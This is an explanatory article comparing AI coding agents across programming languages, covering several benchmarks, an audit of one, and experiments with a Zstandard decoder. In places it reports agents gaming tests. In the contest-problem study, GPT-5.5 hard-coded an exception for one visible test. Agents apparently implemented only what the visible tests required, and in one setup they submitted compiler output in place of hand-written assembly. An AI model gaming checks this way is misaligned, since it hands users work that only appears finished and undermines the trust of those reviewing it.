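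Rust failed because its first trial came before the link existed. It failed once in each phase, which fits a single trial failing twice. When Luu rescored the Rust programs by running each agent's own program, all of them passed. Endoh's reasoning about the hallucination would have been sensible if the trials had been isolated from each other, but the later Rust trials passed only because an agent working in another language had changed the folder they shared.

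Endoh let the agents run commands without asking for permission. Because this can damage a computer, he ran the whole benchmark inside Docker, software that isolates programs from the rest of the machine. But all the trials evidently used the same parent folder, so they weren't isolated from one another.

Luu did not give a cause for the Haskell failure, which happened in the first phase of one trial. It could be a real error in a program, another fault in the tests or the same wrong path. Whatever the cause, one failure is almost no evidence about static languages, because a language picked at random from the 13 would be static slightly more than half the time.

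### Tests that checked too little

Two other tests passed whatever the value they were supposed to check. In Git, every snapshot records its parent, the snapshot that came before it. One test returned to an old snapshot, saved a new one, and then looked at whether the new snapshot named the old one as its parent. In outline, it ended like this:

```
if the parent is correct:
    pass
otherwise:
    pass
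```

The test could still fail if saving the snapshot caused an error, but a program that recorded the wrong parent, and so scrambled the order of the history, would pass. Luu suspected a copying mistake.

The agents could also read all of the tests while they worked, and Endoh had no held-out tests to score them with. Luu found that many of the programs passed despite leaving out large parts of the specification. He suggests that the agents may have worked out what the tests required and done only that, or that the tests may have been so thin that an incomplete program could pass even if the agent wasn't aiming only to pass them. The prompt told the agents to implement the specification, but their programs were checked only against the test script.

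Readers had noticed the thin coverage months earlier. In a thread about the post on the programming forum Lobsters, one commenter called the test suite "very bare bones and happy path focused", meaning it mostly checked what happens when nothing goes wrong. Another objected that few useful prototypes are only 200 lines long, so the data could not support Endoh's conclusion about "prototyping-scale tasks".

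The missing features affect the cost figures as well as the scores, because an agent that skips part of the job finishes sooner and costs less. If agents left out more in Ruby than in Java, some of Ruby's lead would come from doing less work. Luu doesn't break down the omissions by language, so the size of this effect is unknown.

He also noticed that Claude Code went from version 2.1.66 to 2.1.68 during the experiment, and thought that this and a handful of similar issues were probably minor.

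### What is left of the result

The scores are no longer useful for comparing languages. Flaws in the benchmark caused Rust's failures, Haskell's one failure is unexplained, and both complete and partial programs could pass. The scores therefore no longer support the suggestion that difficult languages make agents fail.

The times and costs are more reliable, because Endoh recorded what the sessions really took. The broken path still affected some of them, most obviously in the first Go trial, since an agent wastes time on an impossible test. Go's times had a standard deviation of 34.5 seconds in the first phase and 12.3 in the second. If that one trial caused the entire first-phase spread, it took about two and a half minutes longer than the others, and without it Go's average for that phase would fall from 48 seconds to about 40. The fault could not plausibly have added more than that,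 and Java, Perl and Lua had spreads just as large without having to repair the test. Correcting for the fault might bring Go closer to JavaScript, but it would not reverse their order.

Ruby, Python and JavaScript were therefore the cheapest choices for this task, subject to the doubt about unfinished work, and adding a type checker raised the cost. They cost 11 to 14 cents less per program than Go. Endoh cares more about the time. He argues that a programmer who waits 30 seconds for a result stays more focused than one who waits 60, and that the difference adds up over a day of short requests. It doesn't matter to Luu, because his agents run for so long that he does something else in the meantime.

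Endoh's defense of dynamic languages against the charge of hidden bugs looks weaker after the audit. He granted that untested parts of a dynamic program might contain type errors. But he argued that type errors are among the easiest to find and fix, and that an agent that made many of them would make just as many logic errors, which no type checker catches. His argument is reasonable when the tests are thorough, but here they skipped large parts of the specification, and a compiler would still have checked the code for those parts.

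It is unclear whether Endoh has responded to Luu. The copy of his project listed as mame's *ai-coding-lang-bench* (2026), after his username, was last changed on 5 March, the same day as the post and five months before the audit. Anyone could use his published logs and programs to score the other languages again, as Luu did for Rust.

Endoh agreed with his critics about size. One reader joked that the experiment was predictive for "about the first four minutes" of a project's life, and others wanted agents to change an existing codebase, where types might help them find their way around. Endoh addressed the general objection in the post itself. He wrote that static typing might well have the advantage on larger programs, but that a large benchmark that treats 15 languages fairly is hard to design, and that someone should try. He still thought the old strategy of starting in a dynamic language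 and moving to a static one later might be right, especially if agents turn out to translate the code well. Luu's two tasks were both much larger than Endoh's, and the bigger one, rebuilding Pandoc, took most of the agents at ultra effort more than 12 hours.

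## Contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml

Endoh could only guess why the model took so long over a short OCaml program, since he had a single task and no separate count of the model's reasoning. In July 2026 Wu and colleagues published a study with a much fuller record. They had agents solve a hundred programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, over 2,000 sessions, and then reran every draft the agents had saved. The agents usually generated the fewest tokens in Python on a typical problem, but Python did not always take the fewest tokens in total over the whole set.

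"Tokenmaxxing" in the paper's title is slang for deliberately inflating AI use, which some programmers do to meet company targets. Wu and colleagues think the practice is pointless and jokingly offer their ranking to anyone who has to do it anyway.

### How the sessions worked

The problems come from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from programming-contest websites. A typical problem describes some input, such as a list of numbers, and asks for a program that prints the right answer. Of the 880 problems, 499 work in any language, and Wu and colleagues picked 100 of these at random. Five models attempted each of the 100 problems once in each language. Anyone can download three of the models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and GLM-5.2. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

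All five ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that works with any model. Agents started with the OCaml and Rust project files already in place, whereas in Endoh's experiment they had to create them. A session ended when the agent submitted its program, used 40 turns or ran for ten minutes.

The agents could see every test. Each problem came with 2 to 45 tests (median 22) and a script that ran them all. According to the instructions, these were the only tests that mattered, and the agent should submit as soon as they passed.

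### Comparing languages on the same problem

Contest problems differ enormously in difficulty. One may take a few hundred tokens and another tens of thousands, so a plain average mostly reflects the hardest few. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each problem its own baseline cost and then estimates how much each language adds:

log(tokens) = baseline for the problem + effect of the language + chance

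The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so reversing it at the end gives each language's effect as a ratio. Suppose an easy problem takes 500 tokens in Python and 650 in OCaml, while a hard one takes 10,000 and 13,000. The gaps are 150 and 3,000 tokens, but the ratio is 1.3 both times, and both problems count equally towards the estimate.

The table gives each language's output tokens as a multiple of Python's. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets show roughly the range of ratios that fit the data. If an interval includes 1, the language may use no more tokens than Python.

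| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 (0.70–1.04) | 1.07 (0.88–1.31) | 1.44 (1.18–1.75) |
| Qwen | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.20 (1.02–1.41) | 1.69 (1.44–1.98) |
| GLM | 1.34 (1.09–1.65) | 1.57 (1.28–1.93) | 1.54 (1.25–1.88) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 (1.18–1.43) | 1.36 (1.24–1.49) | 1.30 (1.19–1.43) |
| Sonnet | 1.18 (1.08–1.28) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.28 (1.18–1.39) |

Every model used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, by 28% to 69%. In Java and Rust, Gemma used about as many tokens as in Python, while the other four models used 16% to 57% more. For GLM and GPT-5.5, the estimated increase is slightly larger for Rust than for OCaml, but the intervals overlap too much to separate the two languages. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as strongest for OCaml across all models.

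All of these differences are small compared with the differences between problems. The choice of problem accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in cost, depending on the model.

The ratios count only the tokens the model generated, including its reasoning. Wu and colleagues left input out of their main comparison because caching makes it much cheaper, but this makes OCaml look more efficient than it is with the weaker models. Gemma's median OCaml session used 84,781 input tokens, compared with 9,558 for Python. GPT-5.5's used 5,633 for OCaml and 4,770 for Python.

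The language made little difference to whether the agents succeeded, except for Gemma. GPT-5.5 wrote a passing program at some point in 97% to 100% of its sessions, depending on the language, and Sonnet in 92% to 96%. Gemma's rate was 62% in OCaml and at least 82% in the other three languages. GLM's published rates of 97% to 100% look too high, because they seem to leave out about a quarter of its sessions, which timed out. If those count as failures, GLM solved 75 to 77 problems in each language.

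### The total for all hundred problems

The token ratio for a typical problem can mislead someone who pays for the tokens on every problem. Suppose a language uses 30% more tokens than Python on nine easy problems, which take 1,000 tokens each in Python, and 10% fewer on one hard problem, which takes 50,000 in Python. Python uses fewer tokens on nine of the ten problems, but its total is 59,000, compared with 56,700 for the other language.

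Something similar happened in the study. The next table shows the number of output tokens per solved problem, including tokens from failed sessions.

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31,768 | 23,928 | 29,190 | 45,390 |
| Qwen | 22,451 | 26,832 | 22,065 | 27,331 |
| GLM | 1,979 | 2,511 | 3,217 | 3,251 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,998 | 2,150 | 2,630 | 2,181 |
| Sonnet | 6,099 | 4,795 | 4,534 | 5,648 |

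By this measure, Python ranked best for only two of the five models and worst for Sonnet. OCaml's disadvantage was also smaller. Averaged over all sessions, solved or not, GPT-5.5 used 6% more tokens in OCaml than in Python, and Sonnet used 5% fewer.

These totals are less reliable than the ratios, because a few hard problems dominate them and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The limits on turns and time also cut short the most expensive sessions. Gemma hit a limit in 51 of its 100 OCaml sessions, so its OCaml total would probably have been much higher without the limits. Still, a programmer who wants to save money has reason to look at both tables before choosing Python.

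### Fighting the compiler

To find out where the tokens went, Wu and colleagues ran the full set of tests on every version of a program that an agent saved, then compared the results with those for the version before. They sorted the changes into seven kinds. An invented session with three tests shows four of them:

```
version 1    fail  fail  fail
version 2    fail  fail  fail    stuck
version 3    pass  pass  fail    improved
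version 4    pass  pass  pass    breakthrough
version 5    pass  pass  pass    stay
```

The remaining labels cover new versions that lost some passing tests, lost some while gaining others, or lost them all. GPT-5 mini then labeled the work between each version and the next, using a list of twelve activities such as fixing a bug, checking the result or tidying the code. The researchers reviewed all of its labels by hand.

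Gemma's OCaml sessions show how an unfamiliar language can use up tokens. Across the hundred problems, Gemma went straight from one stuck version to another 1,196 times, and in 31% of those moves it went back to a byte-for-byte identical program it had already tried. 92% of its failed versions didn't compile, so the tests could not show whether the method was right. On one problem, Gemma got stuck 14 times with the same method, switching between two earlier attempts towards the end, until it identified the type error. The program then compiled and passed every test.

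These repeats were spread across most of the OCaml problems. Gemma had at least one on 71% of the OCaml problems and on no more than 19% of the problems in any other language. For Qwen, the figures were 60% and at most 12%.

GPT-5.5 rarely had this trouble. In Python, its first version passed every test on 90 of the 100 problems. In OCaml, its first version failed more often, but it moved from one stuck version to another only 13 times across all OCaml sessions. The next table shows the share of output tokens each model spent recovering from errors, including fixing bugs, returning to old versions and resolving problems with files or build tools.

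| Model | Python | OCaml |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 13% | 41% |
| Qwen | 22% | 33% |
| GLM | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 12% |
| Sonnet | 9% | 6% |

Compile errors explain much of why Gemma and Qwen used more tokens in OCaml, but little of the increase for GPT-5.5 and none of it for Sonnet. Sonnet still used 28% more tokens on the typical OCaml problem, mostly to plan and write the program. More than half of GPT-5.5's recovery work in OCaml concerned files and build tools, even though the researchers had already set up the project.

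### Rewriting programs that already worked

Some agents kept generating tokens after they had written a correct program. In the median solved Python session, Gemma generated 1,820 tokens up to its first correct program and another 3,628 afterwards. It generated more tokens after its first correct program than before it in all four languages. GPT-5.5 needed only about 43 tokens to run the tests and submit.

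In Python, Gemma replaced one correct program with another 205 times without a failure in between, more often than in any other language. Over half the changes from one correct program to another were cosmetic or meant to make the program faster, and nobody had asked for either. In one session, Gemma solved the problem on its second turn, then concluded that the logic was not quite right and rewrote the program. It later raised the limit on recursion (a function calling itself) in a program that had none, and the session timed out before it submitted anything. In another, Gemma broke a correct program while trying to speed it up, repaired it, broke it again and submitted the broken version.

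Gemma often didn't run the test script, which would have shown whether its program was correct. In 44 sessions it wrote a correct program without ever seeing the tests pass, and in 43 of those it never ran the script. Instead it tried the examples from the problem statement or inputs it made up, although the instructions gave the exact command for running the script.

Sixteen of those 44 sessions were in Python, and the median one used 45,518 tokens after the program was correct. If that figure is typical, these sessions account for roughly a quarter of all the tokens Gemma generated in Python. This extra usage has nothing to do with types, and it probably explains much of why Python did so badly in Gemma's totals.

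### Working things out in Python first

Agents also used Python when the task called for another language. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. It used Python either for a quick calculation or to write a complete solution, which it then translated.

Working in Python first can help. In a session that required OCaml, Sonnet spent 23 turns on one hard problem writing Python scripts that searched for a mathematical pattern and checked it by trying every possibility. Its first OCaml program then passed all 42 tests. GLM spent 11 turns in Python on the same problem before writing a Rust program that worked immediately. These sessions count as OCaml or Rust sessions, but much of their cost comes from working out the mathematics in Python.

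Other models planned in the code files they wrote. Qwen wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments around it. Sonnet once worked through a problem in a 700-line file called `think.py` before it wrote the Rust version. These notes count as ordinary output rather than reasoning, so a model's reasoning count can leave out much of its thinking.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) found in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* that strong agents that hardly know a language can write a program in a familiar one to generate the code. They set 80 small problems in each of four deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck, whose programs use only eight symbols. Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote a Python program that printed the Brainfuck program. In one case, the 1,884-byte program it wrote by hand failed, while a generated one of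 24,500 bytes passed. Opus solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems when it could work this way, and 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly.

The agents needed a language they already knew well, but it could be a static language instead of Python. When Sharma and colleagues had them generate Brainfuck from Rust, GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems, the same number as with Python, and Opus solved 55. Both did far better than when they wrote Brainfuck by hand.

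### Typing, length and familiarity

Python was the only dynamic language in Wu and colleagues' study. Its advantage over the other three could come from dynamic typing, the huge amount of Python in models' training data, or some other difference. Testing another dynamic language, such as Ruby or Clojure, might have helped to separate these explanations.

OCaml was clearly the most expensive language for Gemma and Qwen. A shortage of OCaml training data is a better explanation than code length, since the OCaml programs were about as short as the Java ones. The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. Wu and colleagues assume that companies' private training data has a similar mix.

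Familiarity doesn't explain everything either. If it did, Java would cost about as much as Python, but it cost 18% to 34% more for four of the five models. GPT-5.5 used about 30% more tokens in both Java and OCaml than in Python, though it must have seen far more Java than OCaml.

Code length may still matter for Java. GPT-5.5's median Java session had fewer reasoning tokens than its median Python session (198 against 244) but more total tokens (890 against 643), so the extra tokens must be in the text it wrote openly, including the program. The three downloadable models' finished programs were 86 tokens longer in Java than in Python at the median. If GPT-5.5's programs differed by as much, the final file alone would account for about a third of the gap. This estimate is rough because it subtracts medians, but the share is much larger than code length seems to have in the slower models' sessions.

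Finished programs made up only a small share of the tokens for Gemma, Qwen and GLM. GPT-5.5 uses so few tokens on these problems that a Python program of 190 tokens, the median for the other three models, would make up about 30% of its median session. As models get better at small tasks, the program itself makes up a larger share of the tokens they use.

Endoh's explanation for OCaml was that the model thought for longer before writing, which the reasoning counts can help test. Qwen and GLM both used more than twice as many reasoning tokens in OCaml as in Python. Sonnet, the model closest to the Claude model Endoh used, had nearly identical medians for the two languages, 234 and 232. Some of Sonnet's thinking may have gone into scratch files and comments, which that count excludes.

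### Visible tests and small problems

Luu is not persuaded by the study. In a footnote to his August essay, he objects that it covers only four languages and tests weaker models than his on toy problems. He also rejects the decision to show agents all the tests. Wu and colleagues defend it as realistic, because programmers normally let agents see the tests and tell them to continue until everything passes. Luu answers that agents that work this way produce brittle code, as he saw when they rebuilt Pandoc.

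Cheating was very rare on these problems. A language model compared each final program with its problem and flagged anything suspicious, and the researchers inspected every flagged case. They found two cases of cheating, both by GPT-5.5 on the same problem. GPT-5.5 had worked out a nearly correct rule, but one visible test contradicted it, so it added an exception for that exact input.

Both sides may be right about their own tasks. A contest problem usually has one short method that handles every input, and finding it is often less work than writing special cases for 22 tests. A document converter has hundreds of separate behaviors, and an agent can partly fake each one. In *SpecBench* (2026), which scores agents on both visible and held-out tests, the gap between the two scores grew with task complexity. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tasks they could pass only by cheating, and they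 cheated less on contest problems than on larger repository tasks. The research group Epoch AI lets agents run some of the tests in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, but holds out about a third because an agent with all of them could store the answers in a table.

The check for cheating, however, looks only for answers copied from the tests, so it would miss a program that copies nothing but fails on some input the tests don't cover. The success rates therefore describe only how often programs passed the tests the agents could see. But two sessions out of 2,000 can't have moved the token ratios, which are the study's main result.

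A more serious objection is that the problems are small. GPT-5.5's median session in OCaml produced 322 more tokens than its median session in Python, which would cost about one cent at the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wu and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large codebases, but they expect agents to waste even more effort there, since real projects offer less guidance than a contest problem with a test script. Luu expects the differences between languages to fade as tasks grow. The totals for all hundred problems give his view some support, because OCaml's disadvantage shrank for most models once the hard problems counted in full. But even the hardest problem required only one short program, which an agent had just ten minutes to write.

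## Writing a Zstandard decoder from its specification

Luu's first task was much larger than a contest problem. He gave each agent the specification of Zstandard, a compression format, and asked for a complete program that unpacks Zstandard files. At medium effort, the mainstream dynamic languages as a group cost less and produced more correct programs. At ultra effort, with the same model and task, the ranking was mixed, and a couple of static languages did best.

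### How Zstandard stores a file

Zstandard, or zstd, is a format for compressing files, like zip. An encoder writes the compressed file, and a decoder restores the original byte for byte. *Zstandard Compression and the 'application/zstd' Media Type* (Collet and Kucherawy, 2021) sets out the format in 45 pages. It is an RFC, part of a series in which engineers publish technical descriptions of how the internet works.

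Much of the saving comes from replacing repeated text with an instruction to copy it. In the phrase `blue sky, blue sea`, the characters `blue s` appear twice. Zstandard can store the phrase like this:

```
text:          blue sky, ea
instruction:   take 10 characters of the text,
               then go back 10 and copy 6
```

The decoder writes `blue sky, `, goes back ten characters, copies `blue s` and adds `ea`. Copying a phrase this short saves no space, but in a log file that repeats the same lines thousands of times, the copy instructions take up far less space than the text.

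Zstandard then shrinks both parts further by giving common values short codes and rare values long ones. It encodes the text with Huffman coding, in which a common letter might become `1` and a rare one `0001`. It encodes the instructions with Finite State Entropy, in which the meaning of the next few bits depends on what the decoder has just read.

A file consists of blocks of up to 128 KB. A block can copy text from earlier blocks and reuse the code tables of the one before it. Later blocks may therefore copy a decoder's early mistake, so a decoder that is almost right can still get most of a file wrong.

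### Exceptions and misprints

The task is unusually well defined. Every valid file has exactly one correct output. Files can also include a checksum, a number calculated from the original data, which a decoder can use to check its output. The RFC has an appendix of decoding tables that programmers can compare with their own.

The decoder is difficult to write because it has to follow many small rules exactly. For example, it must read most of the coded data backwards. It goes to the last byte, skips the zeros up to the first 1, and starts reading at the next bit.

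Copying distances have their own exceptions. Files often use the same distance repeatedly, so the decoder stores the last three, and an instruction can refer to them as 1, 2 and 3. The encoder adds 3 to any other distance to avoid confusion, so "go back 10" becomes 13. But if an instruction copies a match without taking any new text first, 1 means the second most recent distance, 2 means the third, and 3 means the most recent distance minus one.

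A table of examples in the RFC contradicts the rule it illustrates. In one row, the remembered distances are 2222, 1111 and 3333, the instruction takes no new text, and the number is 1. The rule gives a distance of 1111, but the table lists 2221, which would be right if the number were 3. A worked example of Huffman coding also swaps the codes for two values, so a decoder that follows the listed codes reads `0154` instead of the `0145` stated in the text.

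The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* lists seven reported errors in the document, three of them verified. The verified reports correct the table of distances, a decoding table in the appendix that lists its first state twice with different instructions, and the sizes in a header. The RFC Editor has marked the header correction as verified since August 2024. Luu gave the agents the errata along with the RFC. Without the errata, an agent that tested its work against the faulty decoding table might have changed correct code to match it.

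### How Luu set up the experiment

The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Luu preferred Codex to a bare-bones research harness because many programmers use a product like Codex with its built-in options. Each language had 40 runs at medium effort and 40 at ultra. The languages included C, C++, Rust, Haskell, Zig, PHP, Tcl, Clojure, J, Factor and assembly.

Luu scored the decoders on 34 tests that the agents never saw, so each agent had to decide for itself when its decoder was finished. The agents in Endoh's experiment and in Wu and colleagues' study did see their tests. With 40 runs, the uncertainty of an average is about a sixth of the spread between single runs.

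The tests cover cases that a careful reader could easily work out from the RFC, so a decoder with a perfect score can still have bugs. Luu once found a bug that corrupted data even in the official zstd program, which is well tested. The tests also don't measure how a decoder handles a file built to attack it. Collet and Kucherawy highly recommend checking this with fuzz testing, which means feeding a decoder random or damaged input. Luu had an agent briefly fuzz test the C and C++ decoders, where a mistake can expose the computer's memory. The agent reported trying 4,000 inputs on each and finding no problems.

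The agents had no internet access, because models often cheat when they have it. The official program is open source and written in C, so an online agent could download and translate it.

An agent may still have memorized some existing Zstandard code. OpenAI gives February 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, five years after the RFC came out, so the training data very likely included the official program and versions of it in other languages. The experiment may therefore partly measure how well the model can rewrite familiar code in each language. That is a useful skill, but writing a decoder for a company's own file format would test something different.

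### Results at medium and ultra effort

Luu plotted each language's average cost against its average score. At medium effort, with the obscure languages left out, the cluster of dynamic languages was cheaper and more correct than the cluster of static ones. Someone who ran only this half of the experiment could conclude, as many readers of Alderson's post did, that dynamic languages suit agents better.

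Leaving out the obscure languages affects the result, because J and Factor are dynamic and both did badly. Clojure, also dynamic, had an error in nine out of ten programs at medium effort. As in Endoh's experiment, the result therefore favors some popular dynamic languages rather than dynamic languages in general. Luu also found that languages with more code on GitHub tended to do somewhat better, which may explain part of the pattern.

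At ultra effort, the two groups were no longer separate. A couple of static languages did best, and the better results included more static than dynamic languages. This fits Luu's tentative guess about ultra but supports it only weakly, because the scores were bunched near the top.

When most programs pass nearly every test, a few failures can decide how the languages rank. Suppose all 40 decoders in one language pass every test, while in another language 35 do and the other five fail half the tests. The second language averages about 94%, which could put it well down the ranking, although an agent in either language would usually deliver a perfect decoder. Luu doesn't like scores bunching near the top, but a harder task at ultra takes far longer to run.

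The medium results separate the languages better because more programs failed. The ultra results may be more relevant to someone who needs a working decoder. Neither set supports a general rule about typing, because if typing made agents cheaper and more accurate in general, the benefit should not disappear when the user changes the effort setting. Typing could still be one of several influences, strong enough to show up at medium effort on this task.

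Luu also plotted scores against time. A run's time isn't always proportional to its cost, because the agents in an ultra run work in parallel and the user pays for all of them. Neither dynamic nor static languages were consistently faster. At medium effort, the best dynamic languages again beat the best static ones, though the results were fairly close.

### What a $20 decoder means for code length

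Luu mentions a cost of roughly $20 for a decoder. One of Endoh's small Git programs cost between 36 and 84 cents with a different model, so a decoder costs at least 20 times as much. If $20 were the average, 40 runs in one language would cost $800, which helps explain why most comparisons of languages use small tasks or few runs.

At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, $20 buys about 667,000 output tokens or 40 million cached input tokens. OpenAI has since cut input prices by 20% and output prices by 33%, so the same session would now cost about $13 to $16.

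These prices allow a rough estimate of how much a compact language could save. Suppose a decoder takes 10,000 tokens in C and, going by Alderson's widest gap, 2.6 times fewer in Clojure. The Clojure version is then about 6,150 tokens shorter. If the agent writes the program once and rereads it at each of the next 200 steps, the saving at launch prices is:

| Item | Saving |
|---|---|
| Writing 6,150 fewer tokens | $0.18 |
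| Storing them in the cache | $0.04 |
| Rereading them 200 times | $0.62 |
| Total | $0.84 |

That is about 4% of $20. The length of the program and the number of steps are assumptions, and an agent that rewrote its decoder several times would save more. But the saving would have to be many times larger to approach the 62% that a 2.6-fold gap seems to imply. Luu had expected the effect to be diluted like this on a larger problem and was 95% confident that the general claim for dynamic languages would fail.

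### J, Factor and assembly

The very large differences in Luu's results came from obscure languages and assembly, which all did poorly. J fits worst with the idea that compact code is cheap, because it did poorly despite having by far the shortest programs in Alderson's count.

Luu had given 98% odds against J having an advantage, because he thought AI companies probably put little or no effort into creating practice tasks in obscure languages for their models. He says a company with a very large budget could train a model to work well in its favorite language, but he thinks ordinary users are better off with a mainstream one.

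Factor is also unusual in that its programs put values on a stack, and each operation takes its inputs from the top. To add 3 and 4, a programmer writes `3 4 +`. The code is compact, but the writer has to keep track of what is on the stack at every point, which is hard in a decoder because it handles many values at once. Either this style or a lack of practice could explain the weak results, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

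Assembly programs are long because they spell out each instruction for the processor, such as moving a number from memory or jumping to another line. A human would also need much longer to write a decoder this way. In an early version of the experiment, before Luu corrected the setup, the agents avoided this difficulty by writing the decoder in C and submitting the assembly that a compiler produced from it. Those programs did about as well as programs in other languages, so the agents knew how to decode Zstandard but had trouble writing the assembly themselves. Sharma and colleagues found the same with Brainfuck.

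### The byte error in Clojure

Clojure's results depend heavily on one mistake. A byte has 256 possible values, which Zstandard numbers from 0 to 255. Clojure normally runs on the same software as Java and uses Java's bytes, which go from -128 to 127, as Saraiya and Darcy define them in Java's source code. Values from 0 to 127 are the same in both systems, but Java represents each higher value as that value minus 256.

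Take the value 234, which is `11101010` in bits. Java stores the same eight bits but treats them as 234 − 256, or -22. Nothing is lost as long as the program converts correctly between the two. When a Clojure decoder has worked out that the next byte of the file is 234, it has to store that number as a byte, and the obvious function for this fails:

```clojure
(byte 65)              ; 65, the letter A
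(byte 234)             ; error
(unchecked-byte 234)   ; -22, the right eight bits
```

The function `byte` checks that the number is between -128 and 127 and stops the program if it isn't. `unchecked-byte` skips the check and keeps the bits.

People make this mistake too. In *how to cast an int larger than 127 to a byte*, tlehman asked about the same number after finding that Java turned 234 into -22 while Clojure raised an error. In *Handling of unsigned bytes* (2011), a discussion on Clojure's mailing list, Andy Fingerhut posted a small function that avoids the error by subtracting 256 from any value of 128 or more.

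The mistake broke 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders at medium effort and 5 of the 40 at ultra. It is easy to miss because the letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard all have values below 128. A decoder with this error can restore plain English text but crash on a photograph, or on the word "café", whose last letter is stored as bytes 195 and 169. At ultra, the agents may have tried a wider range of files or checked each other's code, though that is a guess.

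The failure rate of 36 in 40 is not strong evidence against Clojure, because it comes from one model repeatedly choosing `byte` over `unchecked-byte`. If that error makes a decoder fail half its tests, it would lower Clojure's average by 45 percentage points at medium and about 6 at ultra. Most programs seldom convert numbers to raw bytes, so the habit would rarely matter on a website or in a script that processes text.

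The cause is a range check in one Clojure function, so dynamic typing is not to blame either. Python is also dynamically typed, and it stores 234 in a byte without an error. Java's static typing would not have caught the problem, because the number is only known once the program runs, and Java's own conversion turns 234 into -22 without an error. Anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort to write Clojure code for images or compressed files should still expect the problem, but a sentence about it in the instructions would probably prevent most cases.

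### The time limit and the removed test

Luu told the agents to ignore speed, but each test had a time limit of 9,000 seconds, or two and a half hours. The largest test involved 4 GiB of data, about 4.3 billion bytes. To finish in time, a decoder had to process:

4,294,967,296 bytes / 9,000 seconds ≈ 477,000 bytes per second

This is less than 0.5 MB per second, which is very slow for the processor Luu used, a core of Amazon's Graviton 5. Large files are also worth testing because 4 GiB is just more than a 32-bit number can count. A decoder that tracks its position in a 32-bit variable can work on every smaller file and fail on this one.

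Apart from programs stuck in endless loops, only eight test runs at medium effort exceeded the time limit. Clojure, J and Tcl had two each, and Factor and PHP had one each. All five languages are dynamic, so the limit was slightly unfair to that group. But each language had 1,360 test runs at medium effort, so two timeouts lower a language's average by only about 0.15 percentage points.

Luu also removed a test that only about 10% of agents passed on the first try. The current release of the official zstd program failed it too. He went back to the RFC and concluded that it was ambiguous about whether an unusual case is allowed. A decoder could therefore follow a reasonable reading of the RFC and still fail the test.

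Programs in some languages passed this test much more often than programs in others. Luu found the pattern interesting but not very useful to measure, since the other tests were meant to check something more straightforward. Keeping the test could have changed the ranking, because one test out of about 35 is worth almost 3 percentage points, enough to reorder languages whose scores are close, as they were at ultra.

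The pattern may arise because languages handle unexpected numbers differently. Some stop with an error, as Clojure's `byte` does, while others continue with a changed value. A decoder could therefore accept or reject the unusual file even if the agent never considered whether the RFC allows it.

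## Reasoning effort, repeated attempts and testing instructions

The byte error broke most of the Clojure decoders at medium effort but only a few at ultra. The language was the same, so how an agent works can matter a great deal on a task like this. Luu ran two more experiments with Zstandard. In the first, a single ultra run gave better value than asking a medium agent to keep trying. In the second, he tried 29 extra instructions, mostly about testing, and 21 scored lower than no instruction.

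### One ultra run or several medium runs

Luu gave ultra a 50% chance of beating medium in a loop, and called this "zero confidence". Ultra should be a smarter approach than telling a medium agent to continue, but OpenAI may have designed its parallel agents to save time rather than money.

Luu's earlier benchmarks had not settled whether more effort is worth paying for. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, he reported that GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, got steadily worse at one optimization task as he raised the effort, but steadily better at writing a game-playing program. Sol did better with ultra than with max, the level below it, on all three of his tasks, and ultra cost less on two of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI reported a modest gain, from 88.8% for Sol to 91.9% for Sol with ultra.

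In the loop, an agent at medium reasoning effort wrote a decoder and the hidden tests scored it. If any test failed, the agent learned that there were bugs but not which tests had failed. Luu withheld the details because an agent that knows the exact failure usually fixes only that one, while a vague report sometimes leads to a more general fix.

This setup gave the medium runs a large advantage, because the loop ended as soon as a decoder passed every hidden test. An ultra agent never saw those results, so it could go on spending money on a decoder that already worked. Suppose that each medium pass has a 50% chance of fixing everything that is still wrong, and that the user allows four passes. If the tests can end the loop early, the average number of passes is:

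1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875

Without a thorough set of tests, the user pays for all four passes, and a later pass may break a working program. Luu considers the setup arguably realistic, and it is for someone who already has such tests.

Ultra still did better per dollar on average, and by a wider margin per hour. Luu's explanation is that a medium agent can get stuck on a bad solution, however many times it retries. He tested this on only one problem, but the result is more convincing because he gave medium an advantage.

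### The Ralph loop

Some programmers think the way to free an agent from a bad idea is to make it forget. Geoffrey Huntley published the best-known version of this in July 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form, which *Loop Engineering* (2026) quotes, it is one line of shell script:

```bash
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line gives Claude Code the same instructions repeatedly. Each pass starts with an empty context, and the agent learns about earlier passes only from the files they left behind. According to Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley wanted to control "context rot", where a model's work gets worse as its context fills up. He also wanted to avoid compaction, where the harness shortens a long conversation.

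Luu was 80% confident that an agent would do better if it kept its context. Codex and Claude Code both have a goal mode, which keeps an agent working towards a stated aim, and neither clears the context by default. He presumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried clearing it and found this less effective. On the Zstandard task, keeping the context did beat the Ralph loop.

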